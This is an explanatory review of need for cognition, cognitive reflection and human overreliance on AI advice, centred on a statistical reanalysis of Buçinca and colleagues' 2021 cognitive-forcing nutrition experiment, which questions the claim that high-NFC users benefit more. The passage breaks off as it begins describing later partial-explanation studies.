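# Need for cognition, cognitive reflection and overreliance on AI

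## The two traits, and how overreliance is measured

Need for cognition (NFC) is a personality trait that describes how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check an intuitive first answer and correct it if it is wrong. Psychologists have long used the two to explain why some people fall for weak arguments or trick questions more than others do. Researchers who study how people work with AI now use them too, because many users show overreliance, which means following AI advice even when it is wrong.

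People who like thinking, or who double-check themselves, seem likely to overrely less on AI. Designers also have a more awkward possibility to worry about: an interface that makes users think before they accept advice might work mainly for people who were already happy to think, which would widen the gap between users. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't support the other.

### Need for cognition

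John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published the first Need for Cognition Scale in 1982. According to *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018), Cacioppo and Petty wrote 45 statements and kept the 34 that best separated university faculty from assembly line workers, groups they had chosen in advance as "high" and "low" in the trait. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them. UBC Sauder's *Need for Cognition (NFC)* page gives "I prefer complex to simple problems" and "Thinking is not my idea of fun" as examples. Agreeing with the second lowers the score.

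An 18-item version followed in 1984 and correlates .95 with the long one. A copy at Wabash College includes the item "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles that I must solve." Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues later shortened the scale to the six items that best distinguished between people. British participants took 115 seconds on average to complete the 18 items and 43 seconds to complete the six. The six-item scale was only slightly less reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to a scale's items are with one another (1 is the maximum), fell from .94 to .90 in the American sample and from .91 to .86 in the British one.

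AI studies often use even shorter scales. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used four items. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) uses three, including "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much." Very short scales are noisy, which makes effects harder to detect. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues cite unpublished work in which a two-item version missed an effect of NFC that longer versions reliably detected.

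Every statement in the three-item version expresses a dislike of thinking. Some people tend to agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire, so they score low in NFC on this scale. If the same people also tend to agree with an advisor, the data will show a link between low NFC and overreliance that comes from their tendency to agree, not from a dislike of thinking.

### Cognitive reflection

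*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the standard measure of cognitive reflection, a set of three short problems called the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). In the best known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test taker has to work out the price of the ball.

Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the pair would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to notice that any is needed.

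Frederick had decent evidence that the wrong answer, 10 cents, comes to mind first. On the answer sheets he often found "10 cents" crossed out beside "5 cents", and never the reverse. Respondents who answered 5 cents estimated that 62 percent of other people would solve the problem, while those who answered 10 cents estimated 92 percent. People who got the problem wrong mostly didn't realize it was misleading, and someone who accepts a wrong suggestion from an AI is in roughly the same position.

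The original test is hard for many groups. Across 3,428 respondents, most of them students at American universities, the average score was 1.24 out of 3, and a third scored zero. At the University of Toledo, 64 percent scored zero. The test can't rank people who all score zero, and many participants have already seen the bat-and-ball problem. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) gives both reasons for using a newer five-item version.

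### A motive, a test score, and ability

NFC is measured by self-report, while the CRT measures performance on problems. How people describe their thinking can differ from how they perform. Women in Frederick's samples scored lower on the CRT than men (1.03 against 1.47), yet they gave higher ratings when asked how long they deliberate before reaching a conclusion.

Frederick also had scores on the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test of general cognitive ability, and self-reported results on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The correlations were as follows.

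| | CRT | Need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | .22 | |
| Wonderlic | .43 | .19 |
| SAT | .44 | .30 |

A correlation of .22 means that the two traits share about 5 percent of their variance. Later studies agree: Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found .26 with their six-item scale, and earlier work lay between .22 and .28. So a finding about one trait says rather little about the other. (The .30 between NFC and the SAT rests on only 64 people.)

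The CRT is much harder to separate from ability than NFC is. If high CRT scorers resist wrong AI advice, they may be checking more, or they may just be better at the task, often because of higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* defends the test on the grounds that it captures a tendency to spend as little thought as possible, which intelligence tests do not assess in the same way. Researchers still dispute how much of a CRT score reflects numerical skill rather than reflection.

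### Why either trait should reduce overreliance

One argument comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, effortless kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). Frederick contrasts recognising a maths teacher's face, which takes no effort, with working out the square root of 19,163, which takes deliberate calculation.

Buçinca and colleagues apply this to AI advice. Checking a suggestion and its explanation takes System 2 thinking, and people avoid effort. They say users therefore form a general impression of whether the AI is competent and act on that instead of judging each suggestion. An explanation may increase overreliance if users take its presence as a sign of competence and don't read it closely.

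On this account, to catch a bad suggestion, a user must suspect that it needs checking, be willing to check it, and be able to. Cognitive reflection bears most directly on the suspicion and NFC on the willingness. However, the argument for cognitive reflection has a gap, because the CRT measures whether people check their *own* first thoughts, and an AI's suggestion comes from outside. Someone who has learned to distrust their intuitions could rely on AI more for that reason.

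The other argument comes from research on persuasion. In the classic experiment, reported in 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris gave students from the top and bottom thirds of the NFC scale either strong or weak arguments for introducing comprehensive exams at their university. Both groups found the strong arguments more convincing, but the difference was larger among high-NFC students. It seemed that people who enjoy thinking weigh an argument's merits, while others rely more on surface cues such as who is making it.

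In the 1983 study, good arguments persuaded high-NFC people more than low-NFC people, so the result doesn't show that high-NFC people are harder to persuade. It implies less overreliance on AI only where the AI's wrong answers come with visibly poor reasons. If a chatbot gives a fluent and plausible case for a wrong answer, close reading may not help, and could conceivably hurt.

### Does the persuasion finding replicate?

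The experiment only partly replicated in Many Labs 3 (Ebersole et al., 2016), a project that repeated ten psychological effects at about twenty sites. Among 2,365 participants, argument strength again had an effect (*p* < .001), but its interaction with NFC, the main point of the original experiment, did not reliably appear (*p* = .72).

The contrast is clearer in the effect sizes, measured by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that an effect explains, excluding variation explained by the other effects. For argument strength, it dropped from .59 in 1983 to .033. For the interaction, it dropped from .17 to about .00005, with a confidence interval that had an upper limit of .002.

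Critics had a reasonable complaint about the questionnaire. Many Labs 3 used six items picked for their high loadings in earlier work, and they had an alpha of .67, against .87 for the full scale. By the standard correction, a drop in reliability of that size should shrink the explained variance by only about a quarter, which would leave most of the 1983 effect intact. Comparing only the top and bottom thirds, as the original study had done, did not produce a significant effect either (*p* = .29).

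Luttrell, Petty and Xu then revised the procedure and found the interaction again. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) used the revised procedure with 1,219 participants at nine locations. They also found the interaction, but it was much smaller. Its *f*², a related measure of effect size, was 0.025, compared with about 0.20 for the 1983 result. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs 3 one, but still recommended using it with large samples.

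The effect probably exists but is small. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Many Labs 3 outcome as "mixed". FORRT also records that in 2025 Molden could not reproduce a related 2018 result by Sandra and Otto, which linked NFC to how much mental effort people put in for a reward.

The size of the interaction matters more for AI research than the verdict, because it determines how many participants a study needs. An experiment needs about 315 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction with an *f*² of 0.025, and about 1,300 if the effect is at the bottom of the 2017 confidence interval (0.006). Buçinca and colleagues had 199 participants, and *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) had 288.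 Their participants each made a series of decisions, which removes some noise, and nobody knows whether effects in AI tasks are as small as those in persuasion. But if they are, a study of a few hundred people that finds no interaction is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Measuring overreliance

To measure overreliance, experimenters usually plant errors or pick cases that the AI gets wrong. Buçinca and colleagues define overreliance as the percentage of wrong-advice trials (those on which the AI's suggestion is incorrect) where the participant's answer agrees with the AI's. This measure is insufficient alone, because a user who ignores the AI altogether scores zero for overreliance but gets no benefit from its correct suggestions. Cau and Spano therefore describe the goal as *appropriate* reliance, which means accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones.

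Many studies report accuracy on wrong-advice trials instead, and this is harder to interpret. Suppose that users can choose whether to open the AI at all. Three things then affect how often they are right: how often they consult the AI (open or ask it), how often they follow it (adopt its answer once they have seen it), and how often they solve the problem when they rely on themselves. If *c*, *f* and *s* are those three proportions, and if seeing a wrong answer and rejecting it leaves *s* unchanged, then

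accuracy on wrong-advice trials = (1 − *c* × *f*) × *s*

Here are three invented users, each with 100 wrong-advice trials.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consults the AI (*c*) | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Follows it once consulted (*f*) | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Solves the problem alone (*s*) | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Adopts the AI's wrong answer | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Gives a different wrong answer | 24 | 24 | 54 |
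| Gives the correct answer | 36 | 36 | 36 |

All three get 36 right. But Cleo almost never follows bad advice and just finds the problems hard, while Ben follows nearly all the advice he sees and is safe only because he seldom looks at any. An experimenter who had only their accuracy scores would call them equally resistant to wrong advice.

Buçinca and colleagues sort answers on trials where the AI's advice is wrong into those that follow the AI, those that are wrong in some other way, and those that are correct. This is enough to tell Cleo from Ana, but telling Ana from Ben also requires a record of when each of them opened the AI. That record shows how often they override the AI, meaning they reject its answer after seeing it.

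In some tasks, participants can't be wrong in a different way from the AI. In Cau and Spano's loan task, they either approve or reject an application, so anyone who disagrees with the AI's wrong answer gives the right one. Agreement with the AI also doesn't prove that it influenced the user. If an AI answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, many users would have given that answer without it.

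One way round this is to ask people for an answer first, show them the AI's, and count how often they switch. Researchers call the result the switch fraction. But deciding first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice, so the measurement changes the behaviour it is meant to record. Using a control group that does the same problems without AI avoids this, but the experimenter can then estimate *s* only on average.

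Each trait could act through a different part of the formula. High-NFC people might open the AI less because they enjoy working on the problem. High CRT scorers might follow it as readily as everyone else and still be right more often, purely because their *s* is higher.

### Predictor or moderator

The first claim is that a trait predicts overreliance: with the same interface, people higher in NFC follow wrong advice less. The second is that the trait is a moderator, a variable that changes the size of another variable's effect. Here the effect in question is that of an intervention such as cognitive forcing. A regression can hold both claims at once:

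overreliance = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × forcing + *b*₂ × NFC + *b*₃ × (forcing × NFC) + error

Overreliance is the share of trials with wrong AI advice on which a person followed that advice. "Forcing" is 1 for people who had the forcing step and 0 for people with a simple explanation design, which shows the suggestion and its explanation at once. "NFC" is the person's score minus the sample average, so it is 0 for an average person. Many Labs 3 used an equation of this form, with argument strength (strong or weak) in place of the interface.

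- *b*₀ is the overreliance of a person with average NFC under the simple design.
- *b*₁ is how much forcing changes overreliance for that average person.
- *b*₂ is the difference that one point of NFC makes under the simple design. This is the first claim, and it calls for a negative number.
- *b*₃ is the interaction term: how much the effect of forcing changes with each point of NFC. This is the second claim.
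- The error is whatever else makes people differ.

The effect of forcing on a person is *b*₁ + *b*₃ × NFC. As an example, we can compare someone one point above average in NFC with someone one point below, using invented values of 0.50 for *b*₀, −0.15 for *b*₁ and −0.05 for *b*₂.

| | High NFC | Low NFC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple design | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Forcing, *b*₃ = 0 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
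| Forcing, *b*₃ = −0.10 | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Forcing, *b*₃ = +0.05 | 35% | 35% | none |

In the second row, the trait predicts overreliance but doesn't moderate the effect of forcing, which helps both people equally. In the third row, both people are better off than before, but the gap between them has tripled. Public health researchers call this an intervention-generated inequality, a gap that grows because an intervention helps the better-off group more.

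Splitting the sample at the median NFC score and testing the intervention in each half separately is a common shortcut, but it does not test *b*₃. If forcing cut overreliance by 20 points in the high half and 10 in the low half, each with a standard error of 8, only the first result would be statistically significant, which would look like moderation. But the difference between the two effects would be 10 points with a standard error of about 11, and could easily be chance.

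It is also unclear from theory which sign *b*₃ should have. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier interface research in which high-NFC people gained more from features that took mental effort to use, which suggests a negative value and a growing gap. But according to the encyclopedia entry *Need for Cognition*, people low in the trait can think as much and as well as anyone when a situation strongly calls for thought, which supports the opposite guess. If a forcing step creates such a situation, it should help low-NFC users most, because high-NFC users were already doing the thinking.

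## The 2021 nutrition experiment: who gained from being made to think first

Theory can't settle whether forcing should help high-NFC or low-NFC users more, but Buçinca and colleagues collected data on the question. They showed people photos of meals, gave them advice from an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time, and compared interfaces that displayed the advice at once with interfaces that tried to make people think first. They concluded that forcing reduces overreliance and that it benefits high-NFC people more. The evidence that forcing reduces overreliance is good, but the evidence that high-NFC people benefit more is much weaker, as readers can check from the averages and standard errors in the paper.

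### Where cognitive forcing came from

Cognitive forcing began as advice to doctors. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that thinking errors underlie most wrong diagnoses in emergency departments. Croskerry's remedy was metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Doctors would learn the standard pitfalls and train themselves to stop and check when they were likely to fall into one. The method relied on doctors remembering to use it rather than on any change to the hospital.

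*Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) later grouped these habits with other "forcing functions", which differ in how much choice they leave people. A strict example is removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards so that nobody there can use one by mistake. Checklists and looking for evidence against a first impression are milder. Surgical teams sometimes take a planned time-out, and some emergency physicians assess the patient before reading the nurse's notes. Making users wait for an AI's suggestion resembles the time-out, and making them decide before they see it resembles assessing the patient first.

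These methods have a modest record in medicine. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 26 studies and estimated that such tools can bring small improvements in accuracy. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested an on-screen checklist that doctors and medical students had to complete before they could move on. On average, participants got 2.8 of ten tricky cases right with the checklist and 3.1 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial had 76 usable participants, less than half the number its designers wanted. The checklist group took hardly any longer (1,472 seconds against 1,359), and O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether people had clicked through the checklist without stopping to think.

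### The meals, the AI and the interfaces

Participants looked at a photo of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. They then picked a replacement from another list of about ten, aiming for something low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. Someone choosing at random would pick the right carbohydrate source 10 percent of the time and get both choices right about 1 percent of the time.

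For the replacement to have a right answer, Buçinca and colleagues needed a formula. They used a database of the flavour molecules in 936 ingredients and defined the similarity of ingredients *A* and *B* as

*F* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

which is the number of molecules that the two share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. They then ranked the candidates by the harmonic mean of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction, an average that is high only when both are high.

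The AI was a script, which let the researchers control its mistakes. On wrong-advice trials, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and always suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate ingredient instead. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and its four best replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. A user could therefore catch the error by noticing that an ingredient in the photo, such as rice, was missing from the list.

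Two simple explanation designs showed all this immediately. One of them added a statement of the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. Three other designs used cognitive forcing:

- On demand: the suggestion and explanation appeared only if the user clicked a button.
- Update: the user made a decision alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change the decision.
- Wait: a message announced that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

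A further condition had no AI at all.

The researchers recruited 260 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They removed 49 who, in more than 55 percent of questions, had chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate, and 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper doesn't cover. The remaining 199 each completed two blocks of questions, with a different, randomly chosen design for each block. Each block had 12 scored questions, three of them with wrong advice, so each person saw wrong advice on only six scored questions.

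### What forcing did on average

| | No AI | Simple explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the carbohydrate source, wrong-advice trials | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Fully correct, wrong-advice trials | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Found the carbohydrate source, all trials | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Fully correct, all trials | 17% | 35% | 33% |

(In the no-AI column, "wrong-advice trials" means the same meals without any advice.)

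People found the carbohydrate source about half the time on their own, but only 8 percent of the time when a simple design gave them wrong advice. Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of that loss. It also reduced overreliance in the strict sense, as the share of people who chose the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 64 to 48 percent (*p* = .003). The share who chose some other wrong ingredient hardly changed, so most people who stopped following the AI got the answer right.

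Forcing did not improve accuracy over all trials, although Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that it would. It improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, but lower accuracy when the AI was right offset nearly all of that gain. The AI's advice was correct in three quarters of the trials, and the overall averages imply that people found the carbohydrate source on about 72 percent of those trials with the simple designs and 67 percent with forcing.

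Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the photo would have been fully correct 75 percent of the time, more than twice as often as the participants. Participants lost far more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, which limits what forcing could achieve here. Overreliance can still matter, since in a hospital one type of error can do much more harm than the other.

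The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. The paper has no figures on how often people clicked the on-demand button, so readers cannot tell whether people who went against the AI's advice in that design had seen it and rejected it or had never looked at it.

### The breakdown by need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues also wanted to know who benefited. They thought motivation to think was the relevant variable for an interface that demands thought, whereas audits of AI systems often break results down by race or gender. Based on earlier interface research on NFC, they treated high-NFC people as the already advantaged group. They took the idea of intervention-generated inequality from Veinot, Mitchell and Ancker, who had warned in *Good intentions are not enough* (2018) that health software can produce it.

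They planned this analysis and included four NFC items in the questionnaire for it, which counts in its favour. As *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* points out for medical research, a difference between subgroups is far more convincing if the researchers expected it. But participants answered the items after the first block of questions. Someone who had just struggled with questions about a dozen meals might have been more likely to agree that thinking isn't fun, so the scores may partly reflect how the task had gone.

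The researchers split the sample at the median NFC score. With either kind of AI help, the high-NFC half made fully correct decisions on 44 percent of all trials and the low-NFC half on 23 percent. The results on wrong-advice trials were as follows.

| | High NFC, simple | High NFC, forcing | Low NFC, simple | Low NFC, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
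| Chose another wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Found the carbohydrate source | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Fully correct decision | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

(Columns don't add up exactly because the figures are rounded estimates from a statistical model. The last figure is 6 percent in one of the paper's tables and 7 percent in another.)

The claim that forcing mainly helped high-NFC people rests largely on the table's bottom row, where their rate of fully correct decisions rose from 2 to 11 percent (*p* = .002). The low-NFC group's rise from 3 to 6 percent was not significant. But in the row above, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts.

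Participants caught the AI's mistake when they found the carbohydrate source. They then had to choose the best replacement without the AI's help, because its list gave replacements for the wrong ingredient. With forcing, high-NFC participants who had found the source chose the best replacement about 38 percent of the time, and low-NFC participants about 25 percent. So most of the difference in the bottom row comes from guessing which of ten foods does best on an index of flavour molecules and carbohydrate, which has little to do with resisting a wrong AI.

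The top row is more surprising. With the simple designs, high-NFC participants followed the AI's wrong advice on 77 percent of trials and low-NFC participants on 50 percent. Based on the published standard errors, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues don't comment on it, but it contradicts the claim that people who enjoy thinking overrely less.

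Low-NFC participants agreed with the AI less often, but this does not mean they were better at spotting bad advice. With the simple designs, they found the true source no more often than high-NFC participants and made more than twice as many errors of their own. They also seem to have followed the AI less when it was right. Calculations from the totals again suggest that high-NFC participants chose the AI's ingredient on about 85 percent of trials when its advice was right and 77 percent when it was wrong, compared with about 57 and 50 percent for low-NFC participants, so neither group distinguished much between good and bad advice.

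With forcing, the figures were about 81 and 57 percent for high-NFC people and 50 and 37 percent for low-NFC people. By this measure, high-NFC people became a good deal more selective and low-NFC people only somewhat more so. This is probably the best support for the authors' view in their data, but the published numbers aren't enough to calculate a standard error for it.

There is a duller explanation for the whole pattern, which is that some people in the low-NFC half weren't paying attention. A person who picks at random from ten ingredients will choose the AI's wrong one 10 percent of the time, the right one 10 percent of the time and something else 80 percent of the time. Suppose that a third of the low-NFC group did this and the other two thirds behaved exactly like the high-NFC group. The group's results would then look like this:

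| | Simple, supposed | Simple, actual | Forcing, supposed | Forcing, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 55% | 50% | 41% | 37% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 37% | 38% | 37% | 39% |
| Found the carbohydrate source | 9% | 9% | 23% | 26% |
| Fully correct decision | 2% | 3% | 8% | 6–7% |

The fit is close, including for the smaller gain in fully correct decisions. It doesn't prove that a third of the group clicked at random, and carelessness in a dull online task may itself be a sign of low NFC. But the researchers' filter would have missed many random clickers, because most of the ingredients on a list could be on the plate. Anyone who also answered the NFC items at random would have scored near the middle of the scale. If most attentive people scored above the middle, those random answers would have put the clickers in the low-NFC half.

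### The missing test

Even if everyone paid attention, there is a problem with the statistics because Buçinca and colleagues tested each half separately and did not test whether the two gains differed. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reports of randomised trials, warns against this. It recommends a test of interaction and reporting the estimated difference with a confidence interval.

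The paper contains enough to do the test approximately. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, give the formula. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the effects in two separate groups, and SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors, then

*z* = (*E*₁ − *E*₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

For fully correct decisions, the high-NFC gain is 11 − 2 = 9 points, and the low-NFC gain is 3 points (4 if the figure with forcing is 7 percent). Each gain is the difference between two averages that each have a standard error of 2 points, so its standard error is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. The gains differ by 5 or 6 points, with a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4. The same steps give the other two rows below.

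| Wrong-advice trials | High-NFC change | Low-NFC change | Difference | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct decision | +9 | +3 or +4 | 5 or 6 | 4 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Found the carbohydrate source | +21 | +17 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | −20 | −13 | 7 | 11 | 0.6 |

None of these is close to 1.96. The best case for moderation, with *z* = 1.5, has a *p*-value of about .13, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +14 points. This result would also miss the looser threshold of *p* < .10, which researchers sometimes accept for interactions because the tests have so little power. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* adds that they should agree on this threshold in advance.

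Altman and Bland's formula assumes that the two effects come from different people, which is true here. However, some participants saw both a simple design and a forcing design, so the averages within each NFC group are not independent, and the simple formula for the standard error of a gain may be inaccurate. The paper's *F* statistics provide another way to calculate it, because in a comparison of two averages the standard error equals the gain divided by √*F*. The standard error is then 9/√10.55 = 2.8 points for the high-NFC group, as before, and 3/√0.94 = 3.1 for the low-NFC group, so *z* becomes 1.4. If the low-NFC gain is 4 points, *z* is 1.0. For finding the carbohydrate source, *z* stays at 0.5.

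Rounding is a bigger worry, because half a percentage point matters when the numbers are this small. If the 6 and the 7 percent are the same figure rounded in two directions, it must be about 6.5, and then *z* reaches only about 1.6 even with the most favourable rounding of all the other numbers. The formula also assumes large samples and roughly normal estimates, which is doubtful for percentages so near zero. Someone with the original data could run a more accurate test, but it would be unlikely to show a clear interaction.

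Altman and Bland give a similar example from a review of trials of hormone replacement therapy. The treatment cut fractures by 33 percent in younger women, which was significant, and by 12 percent in older women, which was not. The difference between the two effects was not significant (*z* = −1.24), so we can't conclude from these results that the therapy works only in younger women.

### Why one significant result and one non-significant result is so common

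Suppose a treatment works equally well for everyone, and a study is just large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting its effect. If the researchers split the sample in two, each half has only about a 50 percent chance of detecting it. As *p value variability and subgroup testing* explains, exactly one of the halves will then reach significance 50 percent of the time. The nutrition experiment is close to this case, because its overall effect on fully correct decisions was about three standard errors, which would leave about two in each half. So even if the effect didn't depend on NFC, there was roughly an even chance of a result that looked like moderation.

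The raw counts are also small. Participants made 663 decisions on wrong-advice trials with some form of AI, and 306 of these came from low-NFC participants. If those 306 were split evenly across the five designs (two simple, three forcing), the low-NFC group made about 180 of them with forcing and got around a dozen fully correct. Ten more correct answers would have given the low-NFC group the same gain as the high-NFC group.

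A sample this size also cannot rule out an interaction. With a standard error of 4 points, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in gains only if the true difference was about 11 points, which is more than the high-NFC group's whole gain. If the true difference was 5 points, the chance was about one in four, and raising it to 80 percent would have taken roughly 1,000 people, about five times as many as took part. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives a general rule. In a balanced experiment, the interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect, and we can reasonably expect the interaction to be about half as large as the main effect. The ratio of effect to error is then a quarter as large, and making up for that takes 4² = 16 times the sample.

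The median split weakened the analysis because it treats a person just above the middle of the scale the same as the highest scorer. For a normally distributed trait, this loses about as much information as discarding a third of the participants, and a four-item questionnaire will also put many people near the median in the wrong half. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists median splits made after a disappointing first result among the reasons why so many small studies report interactions. Buçinca and colleagues had planned to split by NFC, so that criticism doesn't apply to them. But they would have got more information from their data by entering NFC as a continuous score in a regression with an interaction term.

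### Which gap, and on what scale

An intervention-generated inequality arises when people who were already better off gain more from an intervention. Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues reviewed evidence on public health programmes in *What types of interventions generate inequalities?* They found signs that media campaigns against smoking had widened the gap between rich and poor, while free folic acid supplements had narrowed a gap. Programmes that depend on individuals changing their behaviour seemed more likely to widen gaps than ones that change prices or hand out resources, though the reviewers call this conclusion tentative. If forcing works like a health programme, it belongs with those more likely to widen gaps, because a pause helps only people who use it to think.

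Lorenc and colleagues add that, strictly speaking, an intervention generates an inequality only if it widens an existing gap or opens a new one, so one has to know who was worse off before. Their example is a programme that reduces smoking more among white people in the UK than among certain ethnic minorities. This would not create an inequality, because smoking is already less common in several of those minorities.

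In the nutrition experiment, too, high-NFC participants followed wrong advice more often than low-NFC participants under the simple designs. Forcing reduced their overreliance by more points, so the gap between the groups shrank from 27 points to 20. High-NFC participants did have an advantage in fully correct decisions over *all* trials, and that gap went from 19 points to 22, a change well within chance. Forcing appears to open a gap only in correct answers on wrong-advice trials, where the groups started out level.

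Starting level may not mean much, however, when nearly everyone starts near zero. With the simple designs, only 2 or 3 percent of these decisions were fully correct, and such a floor effect can hide a real difference in ability. Once forcing gets people to use their own judgement, those who are better at the task will improve more, whether or not they are more motivated to think. Knowing how well each NFC group did without AI would help separate ability from motivation, but the paper doesn't report this.

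Floor effects also make the answer depend on whether changes are measured in absolute or relative terms. Fully correct decisions became more than five times as common in the high-NFC group and about twice as common in the low-NFC group, which sounds more dramatic than a difference of 5 or 6 points. The choice matters even more for overreliance. Forcing reduced it by 20 points from 77 percent in one group and by 13 points from 50 percent in the other, so both groups had the same relative reduction of 26 percent.

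Both ways of counting are valid. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025) gives an example of the opposite pattern, where a risk factor adds 5 percentage points in both groups but doubles the risk in one and raises it by only a third in the other. *Assessing the impact of a public health intervention*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, notes that absolute and relative measures have led to opposite conclusions in health research about whether a programme widened or narrowed a gap. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses yet another scale, the logarithm of the odds. Data Colada warns that an interaction in such a model may differ in sign from the interaction in percentages. The absolute figures are probably more useful to a designer, because they reflect the number of mistakes people make.

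A convincing test for a widening gap would therefore measure NFC before the task, include each group's performance without AI, and recruit far more than 199 people. It would estimate the interaction using a continuous NFC score, with a confidence interval, and give the result in percentage points as well as ratios. Lorenc and colleagues ask researchers to report every planned comparison between groups, significant or not. Buçinca and colleagues did well here by publishing the averages and standard errors for both halves, which readers need to check their conclusion.

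### Who disliked forcing

High-NFC participants, who enjoy thinking, were the ones who minded an interface that demanded it. On a five-point scale, their trust in the AI's suggestions averaged 3.89 with the simple designs and 3.56 with forcing (*p* = .02). Their agreement that they would like to use the system frequently was also lower with forcing, at 3.44 compared with 3.75 (*p* = .03), and they found the forcing designs more complex. Among low-NFC participants, trust was 3.93 with both kinds of design. Their wish to use the system was slightly higher with forcing, at 3.86 compared with 3.73, but this difference could easily be chance.

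These are again separate tests in each half, so the same caution applies. For trust, the difference between the groups has a *z* of about 1.4. For the wish to use the system, it is between 1.7 and 2.0, depending on how the standard errors are estimated. So the evidence that forcing puts off high-NFC people more is, if anything, slightly stronger than the evidence that it helps them more. Lower trust isn't necessarily a bad outcome, since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time and participants who trusted it more also more often chose the wrong ingredients it suggested.

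Buçinca and colleagues saw the dislike as a practical limit, because people may refuse to use systems that make them work. They suggested reserving forcing for decisions where it is likely to help, and perhaps making it stricter for low-NFC users, an early proposal for tailoring assistance to the person. They acknowledged that they had tested only one task, with nothing serious at stake, but expected the results to carry over to other settings because experts making important decisions also take mental shortcuts. Later experiments have tried forcing on other tasks. Participants in the 2021 experiment had to use whichever design they were given. The ratings suggest that high-NFC people would be more likely to switch forcing off if they could, and would then lose whatever extra benefit it gave them.

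## Later tests of forcing: partial explanations, psychiatric risk and AI-written plans

The nutrition experiment used a single task, so its results may be specific to meals and ingredients. Researchers have since tried forcing in route finding, proofreading, psychiatric risk assessment and AI-assisted writing, where it has generally worked less well than it did in 2021. Low-NFC users may also have gained less from it than other people, as Buçinca and colleagues concluded, but the new evidence for this is thin.

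### Explanations with a piece missing

The 2021 designs tried to make users think by controlling when they saw the AI's advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe another technique, the partial explanation, which withholds some of the AI's rationale so that users have to reconstruct what is missing.

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), De Jong, Paananen and colleagues compared partial explanations with full ones and with none in two experiments. In one, 264 participants looked for the shortest path between two points in a graph, a network of points joined by lines. In the other, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar.

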